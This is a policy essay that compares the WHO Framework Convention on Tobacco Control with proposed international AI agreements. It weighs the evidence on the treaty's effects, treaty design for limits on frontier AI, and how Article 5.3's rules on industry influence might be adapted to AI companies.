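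The global average combined opposite results in richer and poorer countries. By 2013, the average adult in high-income countries was smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while the average adult in low- and middle-income countries was smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries, and that companies may have moved their marketing there as rich countries tightened their rules.

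Both findings can be right because they measure different things. Suppose 20 of 100 equally large countries adopt strong measures and cut smoking by 10%, while the other 80 ratify the treaty and change nothing. A comparison between the two groups will show that the measures work, but global smoking will have fallen by only 2%. If the 20 would have acted anyway, the treaty achieved nothing. And if companies respond by advertising more in the other 80, the gap between the groups widens, which makes the measures look even more effective, while the world total hardly changes.

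A newer evaluation is more favorable to the treaty. *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) compared trends in the ten years before and after ratification in 170 countries, excluding China. It estimated that there were 24 million fewer smokers under 25 than the earlier trend implied, a reduction of 15.5%, and 2 million more people aged 45 to 59 who had quit. The first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. Relative to the earlier trend, the number of young smokers fell about twice as fast in the 23 countries that also raised the tax share of the cigarette price by at least ten percentage points as in countries that did not. Tax increases therefore seem to be the most effective measure, although the treaty is weakest on them.

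Paraje and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2019 study by Hoffman and colleagues partly to that study's use of 2003 as the starting point for every country, when most ratified later. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hoffman and colleagues also ran their test from the year the treaty became binding in each country, and again without China, and still found no break. The difference in data probably matters more. The 2024 study counts young smokers instead of cigarettes and takes its figures from a database that fills gaps between surveys with modeled estimates. This smoothing can distort a test for sudden changes, though the results were similar for the 65 countries with the best surveys. The two studies' findings also differ on which countries benefited. In the 2024 study, smoking among the young fell most in the poorest countries, and in rich countries it declined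 more slowly than before.

There is strong evidence that the measures reduce smoking, but much weaker evidence that the treaty caused governments to adopt them. Better data may not settle whether it did, because almost every country joined, leaving few for comparison.

### Framework conventions for AI

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with members well beyond the European Union, has already produced a framework convention on AI. It began negotiations in 2022 and finished in about two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). The convention opened for signature in September 2024. Eighteen countries and the European Union have signed it, but *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes it as still awaiting ratification. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance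 in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), creates no duties aimed at general-purpose models.

Villalobos and Maas make the most careful case for a broader treaty in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. They define a framework convention as a treaty, usually among many states, that begins with vague duties and vague means of carrying them out, then makes both specific through later protocols. They see its main advantage as political. Without such a treaty, the United States and its allies might agree on one set of AI rules while China led a rival group. Both camps might accept general duties on safety and on sharing AI's benefits, and they could postpone the harder questions until scientists understood the risks better. General duties would also set only a minimum, so ambitious governments could go further.

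The drawback is that governments may treat the minimum as enough, and the protocols may come too late. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect eleven years after its parent convention, although the ozone protocol followed its own convention by only four months. Some governments may also join the convention but refuse the more demanding protocols. The tobacco treaty is an example, since by 2020 its protocol had fewer than a third as many parties as the treaty itself.

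Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. The convention would contain detailed obligations where states already agree, perhaps including bans on certain dangerous systems, and vaguer obligations elsewhere. From the start, it would include some way to verify compliance and a list of protocols that states must negotiate, possibly by fixed dates. States that complied could get better access to one another's markets or to the benefits of AI.

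Although the tobacco treaty is a framework convention, most of its duties are specific enough for governments to carry out without a protocol, so the shortage of protocols did less damage than it might have. Guidelines served much of the purpose that the treaty's founders had intended for protocols. An AI treaty could also use guidelines to update testing methods, but a conference that meets every two years would be too slow for models that change every month or two.

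*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a convention with nine possible protocols, starting with one on public safety. That protocol would not regulate low-risk AI, but riskier systems would need licenses based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very dangerous systems, and nobody could develop the most extreme ones until adequate safeguards existed. A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, but eventually it would have to apply everywhere.

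In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) doubt that governments will agree on a single treaty body and expect a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead.

### Few AI proposals cite tobacco

Very few authors cite the tobacco treaty by name as a precedent for AI. Villalobos and Maas mention it once, in a footnote, as an example of a treaty that sets a minimum but no maximum. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a Chinese-led group of experts, lists it in a table of models from other fields, beside the International Health Regulations. The report concludes from the two that countries should share warnings and respond quickly across borders. This lesson fits the Regulations, which require governments to report disease outbreaks, but not the tobacco treaty,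 which has no emergency procedures and deals with a harm that develops over decades.

People who want to limit AI development usually look to arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) draws on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons for its draft moratorium on dangerous AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys arms-control and environmental agreements. The tobacco treaty has not been easy to copy in public health either. Specialists have proposed similar conventions since 2003, but there is still none on alcohol.

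### Restraint that depends on rivals

The neglect of tobacco is partly justified. A government that raises its cigarette tax gets fewer smokers and more revenue even if no other country does the same. Other countries' policies affect the result through smuggling or companies moving their marketing, but a government still has reason to act alone.

Lawyers distinguish law-making treaties, whose duties apply whatever other parties do, from interdependent treaties, under which each party's performance depends on the others'. Villalobos and Maas class framework conventions as law-making. A limit on frontier AI would be closer to an interdependent treaty. Suppose a country gains 10 units if it and its rival both hold back, loses 5 if it alone holds back, and gains nothing if it does not hold back. Holding back is then worthwhile only if the country thinks its rival is more than one-third likely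 to do the same. If the country could also profit by cheating on a rival that held back, the agreement would need penalties as well as trust.

Inspections can make a country more confident that its rival is complying, but the tobacco treaty has no inspections for an AI treaty to copy. If one government exaggerates its progress against smoking, its neighbors lose very little. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposed AI agreements would regulate models trained with computation above a set threshold, partly because large numbers of advanced chips are detectable and come from a few suppliers. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, and regulators would have to revise them as developers learned to get more capability from less computation.

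Even the rules on leaving would need to be different in an AI treaty. A party to the tobacco treaty must give a year's notice, and the wait harms nobody. Finke considers a case in which a country outside an AI agreement starts building a data center large enough to catch up with the members. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so he recommends a four-month notice period, which would let members leave in time to stay ahead.

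Some AI rules resemble tobacco control in that a country benefits from them whatever its rivals do. Examples are rules that protect children from harmful chatbots and rules that help a government learn about serious incidents. Holding back the most advanced models could also be worthwhile for a country acting alone if its leaders believed that their own next model might escape their control. People who think such a loss of control is likely will see rivalry between countries as less of an obstacle than people who expect advanced AI to bring mainly military and economic advantage. But a country that stopped for this reason would still be exposed to its rival's model, so it would still want an agreement.

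A treaty like the one on tobacco could therefore be useful for incident reports, testing standards and consumer protection. It would give safety agencies the kind of support within their governments that the tobacco treaty gave health ministries. A limit on AI training would need verification, and the leading countries would have to take part from the beginning.

### When the home state stays out

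The US failure to ratify the tobacco treaty probably did the treaty little harm. Brazil can tax Marlboros and require warnings on the packs without American help. Smoking still fell in the United States, and ratifying the treaty did not guarantee a decline elsewhere. In China, where state-owned companies sell most of the tobacco, smoking among people under 25 rose from 10.7% in the year of ratification to 13.1% ten years later, according to the figures that Paraje and colleagues use.

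An AI treaty without the United States could still regulate products. Its members could ban companies from selling untested models to their citizens, and if their combined market was large enough, a company might test its model for everyone. But they could not stop the company from training the model in the United States, and they would share the danger if someone stole it or used it to attack computers abroad. Finke estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. Without the United States, a limit on frontier training would miss most of the leading developers, and the other members would have little reason to accept it.

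### The 2026 calls for an AI agreement

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The tobacco treaty was adopted seven years after the 1996 decision to develop it, even though scientists had documented tobacco's harm for decades. The Council of Europe took about two years to produce its AI convention, which contains few specific requirements. A text agreed in one year would probably be general, and its value would depend on how soon states added the details.

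A week later, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, an advantage over a treaty that begins with willing countries. A government can also adopt disclosure and independent checks on its own, as with tobacco. Burnham also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. That problem is harder, because a country that banned such self-improvement would want to know whether its rivals had done the same.

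Only six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promise shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", without deadlines or common limits on risk. The companies' signatures partly make up for the lack of an American one, since OpenAI and Anthropic can change how they train and test models without waiting for the US government. The tobacco treaty gave companies no such role, and its Article 5.3 required governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry.

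## Article 5.3 and the AI industry's influence on policy

Article 5.3, a single sentence in the tobacco treaty, obliges governments to protect their tobacco-control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests" of tobacco companies, in accordance with national law. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the first provision of its kind in an international treaty. *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) reports that researchers have since recommended it as a model for dealing with alcohol, fossil-fuel and agricultural companies. Whether it would suit AI depends partly on why the treaty singled out one industry.

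### The companies' campaign against the WHO

The American lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, and the WHO's director-general appointed a committee of experts to search them. One member was David Kessler, who had led the FDA when it issued the 1996 rule. The committee's report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), found that the companies had tried for years to cut the WHO's tobacco budget, turn other UN agencies against the WHO, and distort the results of scientific studies. They often worked through institutes and scientists whose tobacco funding they concealed. Senior executives drew up one scheme, the Boca Raton Action Plan, in late 1988, according to Time.

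Philip Morris and British American Tobacco denied the accusations and said the WHO had misrepresented their past activities, according to NNBW's *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs*. The documents are strong evidence of what the companies intended but weaker evidence of the damage, and the committee conceded that nobody may ever be able to count the lives lost.

The companies then opposed the treaty itself. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, reviewed more than 4,500 internal documents and found 1,366 relevant. According to two legal analyses commissioned by British American Tobacco, the WHO had the legal authority to negotiate a tobacco treaty, but the company kept questioning its mandate. It also hired a public-affairs firm to draft briefing papers for ministers with the claim that the treaty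 would violate trade law. An international growers' association, which the companies had founded and at times used as a front group, warned that the treaty would ruin farmers.

Even so, the clause got little attention in the negotiations, writes Jacob (2018), who was on the American delegation, in *Administering the Mark of Cain*. An earlier draft told governments to "avoid harmful interference by the tobacco industry". Many delegations found this too strong, particularly those whose constitutions give every lawful interest a right to take part in government, so the negotiators softened the wording and added the reference to national law. Mulvey (2010), who worked for the campaign group Corporate Accountability International, remembers the clause as more deliberate. In *A life-saving precedent*, Mulvey writes that negotiators included it because they knew the companies would fight every measure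 in the treaty.

### The 2008 guidelines

The clause does not explain how governments should protect their policies. In November 2008 the conference of the parties unanimously adopted guidelines on this, which WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013) reprints. The guidelines rest on the premise of a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health policy. Tobacco is addictive and kills many of its users, so a company that sells more of it adds to the disease and death that health ministries try to reduce.

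Officials should therefore deal with the tobacco industry only when "strictly necessary" to regulate it, and in public where possible. They should turn down partnerships, voluntary agreements and help with drafting laws, and should not accept an industry code of conduct in place of enforceable rules. Tobacco companies had often made such offers. After the treaty took effect, they presented themselves as part of the solution and signed voluntary agreements with governments, but the rules they supported did not match the treaty's, according to *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry's behaviour* (Bialous, 2019).

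The longest set of recommendations deals with conflicts of interest. Officials should sell any direct interests in tobacco companies, accept no gifts from them, and tell their institution if they plan to take a job in the industry. Tobacco employees should not sit on committees that set health policy, or on delegations to the treaty's conference. Governments should ban the industry's political donations or at least require full disclosure.

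The guidelines also recommend that tobacco companies regularly report their revenues, marketing, lobbying and philanthropy, and pay penalties for false statements. Governments should give the companies no subsidies or tax exemptions, refuse their charitable contributions, and stop them from publicizing good works, which the guidelines treat as a form of marketing. The public and the rest of government should learn how the industry uses front groups. State-owned tobacco companies should get the same treatment as private ones, and the officials who manage them should not set tobacco policy.

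### How far governments have followed them

Fooks and colleagues checked 155 parties against 24 of the 34 specific recommendations, using government reports, national laws and World Bank data. By January 2015, the parties had implemented 16% of them. Two-thirds of the governments reported taking some action under Article 5.3, but only eight had carried out more than half of the recommendations. Most of the measures counted as implementation were general laws on gifts, political funding and conflicts of interest, which governments had passed for other reasons. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the method missed unwritten practices and only 15 of 104 governments answered the researchers' emails.

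Rules written specifically to implement the treaty usually bind only the health ministry, so a company that can't get a meeting there can try the finance ministry. In 2010 Latvia barred the industry from its committee on smoking, while a person with links to Philip Morris reportedly worked in the finance ministry's tax-policy department. In Uganda, officials in other departments saw Article 5.3 as the health ministry's business, according to Ralston and colleagues. In Bangladesh, officials' ties to tobacco companies delayed the proposed rules.

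Ralston and colleagues conclude that the principle of a conflict of interest has spread widely, but that the rules for managing it remain limited. In 2021, 73% of parties reported having some measures, up from 72% in the previous round. That year, civil-society monitors found that more countries were getting worse at managing industry interference than were getting better. There is little evidence on whether Article 5.3 reduces the industry's influence, because so few governments have fully applied it.

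Limits on meetings may also miss some of the industry's influence, because legislators can pick up its arguments from newspapers or colleagues without ever meeting a tobacco company. In 2024 New Zealand repealed a law that would have banned tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onward. *Looking back and planning ahead* (2025) found that members of the governing coalition regularly repeated the industry's arguments when they defended the repeal, "whether intentional or not".

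### Jacob's objections

Jacob thinks campaigners have turned Article 5.3 into something its negotiators never intended. He discloses that the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, asked him to revisit the treaty and supported his article. But much of his evidence comes from the conference's records, so readers can check it.

He points out that Article 5.3 does not mention exclusion, and that no delegation suggested reading it as a general ban on the industry's participation. Governments adopted the guidelines with little debate because they were not binding, and campaigners then treated them as obligations. Courts have mostly read the text as he does. A Dutch court rejected a suit by an anti-smoking foundation over ministers' contacts with tobacco companies, and an Indian court held that the clause does not forbid officials from attending a conference the industry sponsors. The Dutch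 government tightened its rules anyway after the publicity. This seems legitimate, since a government may choose to follow a recommendation that no court would impose on it.

His complaint about secrecy is stronger. From 2012 the conference closed most of its working meetings to the public and the press and stopped recording what each speaker said. According to Jacob, it twice refused to admit Interpol, the international police organization, to talks on cigarette smuggling because Interpol had worked with tobacco companies to track shipments. In 2014 it also turned away the World Farmers' Organisation.

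Delegates had reasons for these decisions. Uganda's representative said that members of some delegations had felt unable to speak when tobacco companies were among the public. Suspicion of a farmers' group was also understandable, because the industry had used a growers' association before. Weishaar and colleagues show that the companies appealed to good governance and demanded consultation to delay the treaty. But these reasons do not justify excluding Interpol from a discussion of smuggling or failing to record who argued for what. The guidelines recommend public hearings and published records, so a government could follow them closely and still agree with Jacob about the closed meetings.

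### Evidence of capture in AI

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) draws on research about tobacco, oil and drug companies to list 27 mechanisms by which AI companies influence regulation. The mechanisms fall into five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of law, and influence on research and public debate. Two researchers independently labeled each of 100 news articles with the mechanisms it reported, and the team counted 249 instances. The most common group was influence on research and debate, followed by evasion of law. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15.

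The articles came from two samples. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves, but in only 3% of 75 Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits. Job moves between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The researchers had deliberately built the shared collection from articles about capture, so its percentages don't measure how common lobbying is. The Reuters figure doesn't either, because companies do most of their lobbying in private and a reporter covering a summit may never see it.

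The labels were also hard to apply. The two researchers chose identical labels for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common on 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. That probably removed mistakes, but another team might still reach a different count. Some of the categories are also very broad. An executive who says a rule would slow innovation may be right, and a company that ignores copyright law has not necessarily captured a regulator. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs or determine what causes it.

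Their evidence therefore differs in kind from the evidence behind Article 5.3. By 2014 researchers had produced almost 800 publications from the tobacco companies' internal documents (Savell, Gilmore and Fooks, 2014, *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*). There is much less evidence of this kind for AI. Birhane and colleagues cite documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group. The group says the documents show technology companies using direct pressure and covert groups to weaken the EU's AI law. No AI counterpart to the Boca Raton plan is publicly known. Lawsuits might uncover one, or might show that AI companies behaved better than tobacco companies did.

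The comparison with tobacco has its longest history in research funding. In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla argued in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that large technology companies fund universities for some of the same reasons tobacco companies did: to look responsible, to influence research, and to find academics who might be useful to them. In 2025 Stephen Casper and colleagues used the tobacco precedent to warn that calls for more evidence before regulating AI can delay regulation. The comparison has limits, because AI companies also publish much of the evidence that their models can be dangerous. But they choose which results to release, and academics often need their money or computing power to check them. Technology companies also sponsor the conference where Birhane and colleagues presented their study.

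### Designing a contact rule for AI

Birhane and colleagues repeat a call by Kelley Lee, a co-author of the 2017 study of Article 5.3, for binding rules on contact between government and industry. Lee was writing about tobacco, and Birhane and colleagues do not work out what such rules would require for AI. If anyone has drafted an Article 5.3 for AI, the draft is not well known.

An AI version of Article 5.3 could not assume that the industry's interests are irreconcilable with the public's. Health ministries would like people to stop smoking, but few governments want people to stop using AI, and many officials hope it will improve medicine and public services. A developer's interests conflict with the public's on some decisions, such as whether to delay a profitable release for more testing, but largely coincide on others, such as protecting a model from theft.

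Defining the AI industry would also be difficult, whereas cigarette makers are easy to identify. If the definition included every organization that profits from AI, a clause like Article 5.3 would exclude banks, hospitals and most of the experts a government might consult. If it included only the leading developers, their investors and suppliers could still lobby for them.

Near-total exclusion would also leave regulators badly informed. A government laboratory can test cigarettes bought in a shop, but to test an unreleased AI model it needs the developer to provide the model, earlier test results, and staff who can explain how they trained it. The exception for "strictly necessary" contact would allow all of this, but so many meetings with AI developers would qualify that the rule would restrict little contact.

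A better rule would distinguish contacts by subject. If an agency's engineers spent two weeks with a developer testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the agency would log the visit and keep the technical details confidential. If the developer's lobbyist later asked the agency to exempt more models from testing, the agency would publish the request and the minutes of any meeting within a month. The distinction would sometimes be hard to maintain, because a conversation about test results can easily turn into one about what the law should require. Engineers who work beside a company for weeks may also come to share its view of regulation.

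Fooks and colleagues found that most governments that disclose meetings with the tobacco industry publish only the date, the participants and the broad topic. Rules about meetings also leave out letters and telephone calls. A rule for AI should cover letters and calls, and it should apply to trade associations and consultants as well as the companies' own staff. It should also bind the whole government. An AI safety agency is in much the same position as a health ministry, because a developer that dislikes its answer can go to the ministries of finance or defense.

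Those ministries have their own reasons to favor the companies. Birhane and colleagues note that governments depend heavily on large technology companies' infrastructure and count on AI for economic growth. Some are investors too: in August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. A ban on preferential treatment would be unrealistic while governments compete to attract data centers. The guideline on state-owned tobacco companies is a more useful model. Governments could separate the office that buys AI systems or courts investors from the one that decides whether a model is safe to release.

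Refusing all voluntary agreements would have ruled out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which AI companies signed in September and November 2026. As long as the United States has no licensing law, refusing them would give up commitments without getting anything enforceable in return. The narrower recommendation, against voluntary codes that replace enforceable law, fits AI better. A government could accept a pledge for a year and then decide whether to legislate. It could also read a company's draft bill if it published the draft and showed which passages it used.

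A ban on publicizing good works would make little sense for AI companies, whose grants and free services can be valuable in themselves. It would be more useful for developers to disclose what they give to universities, think tanks and campaign groups, and what they spend on lobbying and elections. In the United States, the First Amendment protects much independent political spending, including the $200 million that Silicon Valley pledged to new pro-AI political committees in 2025, but it leaves considerable room for disclosure requirements. Fooks and colleagues found that governments consistently neglected the recommendations on monitoring the tobacco industry, even though following them would exclude nobody from policymaking.

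The rules on conflicts of interest need the least change. Officials who regulate AI should not own shares in AI companies, including stock options from a previous job. Company employees could give evidence to an advisory committee without voting on it. Moves between government and industry are harder to regulate, because few people understand the most advanced models and many of those people work for the developers. An engineer might refuse a government job that meant staying out of the industry for two years afterward. A two-year ban on lobbying former colleagues would restrict the engineer much less and still prevent the most obvious abuse.

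Senior politicians can reasonably face stricter limits, since governments do not choose them for their technical skills. Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, became a shareholder and adviser at the AI company Mistral. In the tobacco study, 27 countries made officials wait before taking certain jobs, but fewer than half of those rules applied to ministers.
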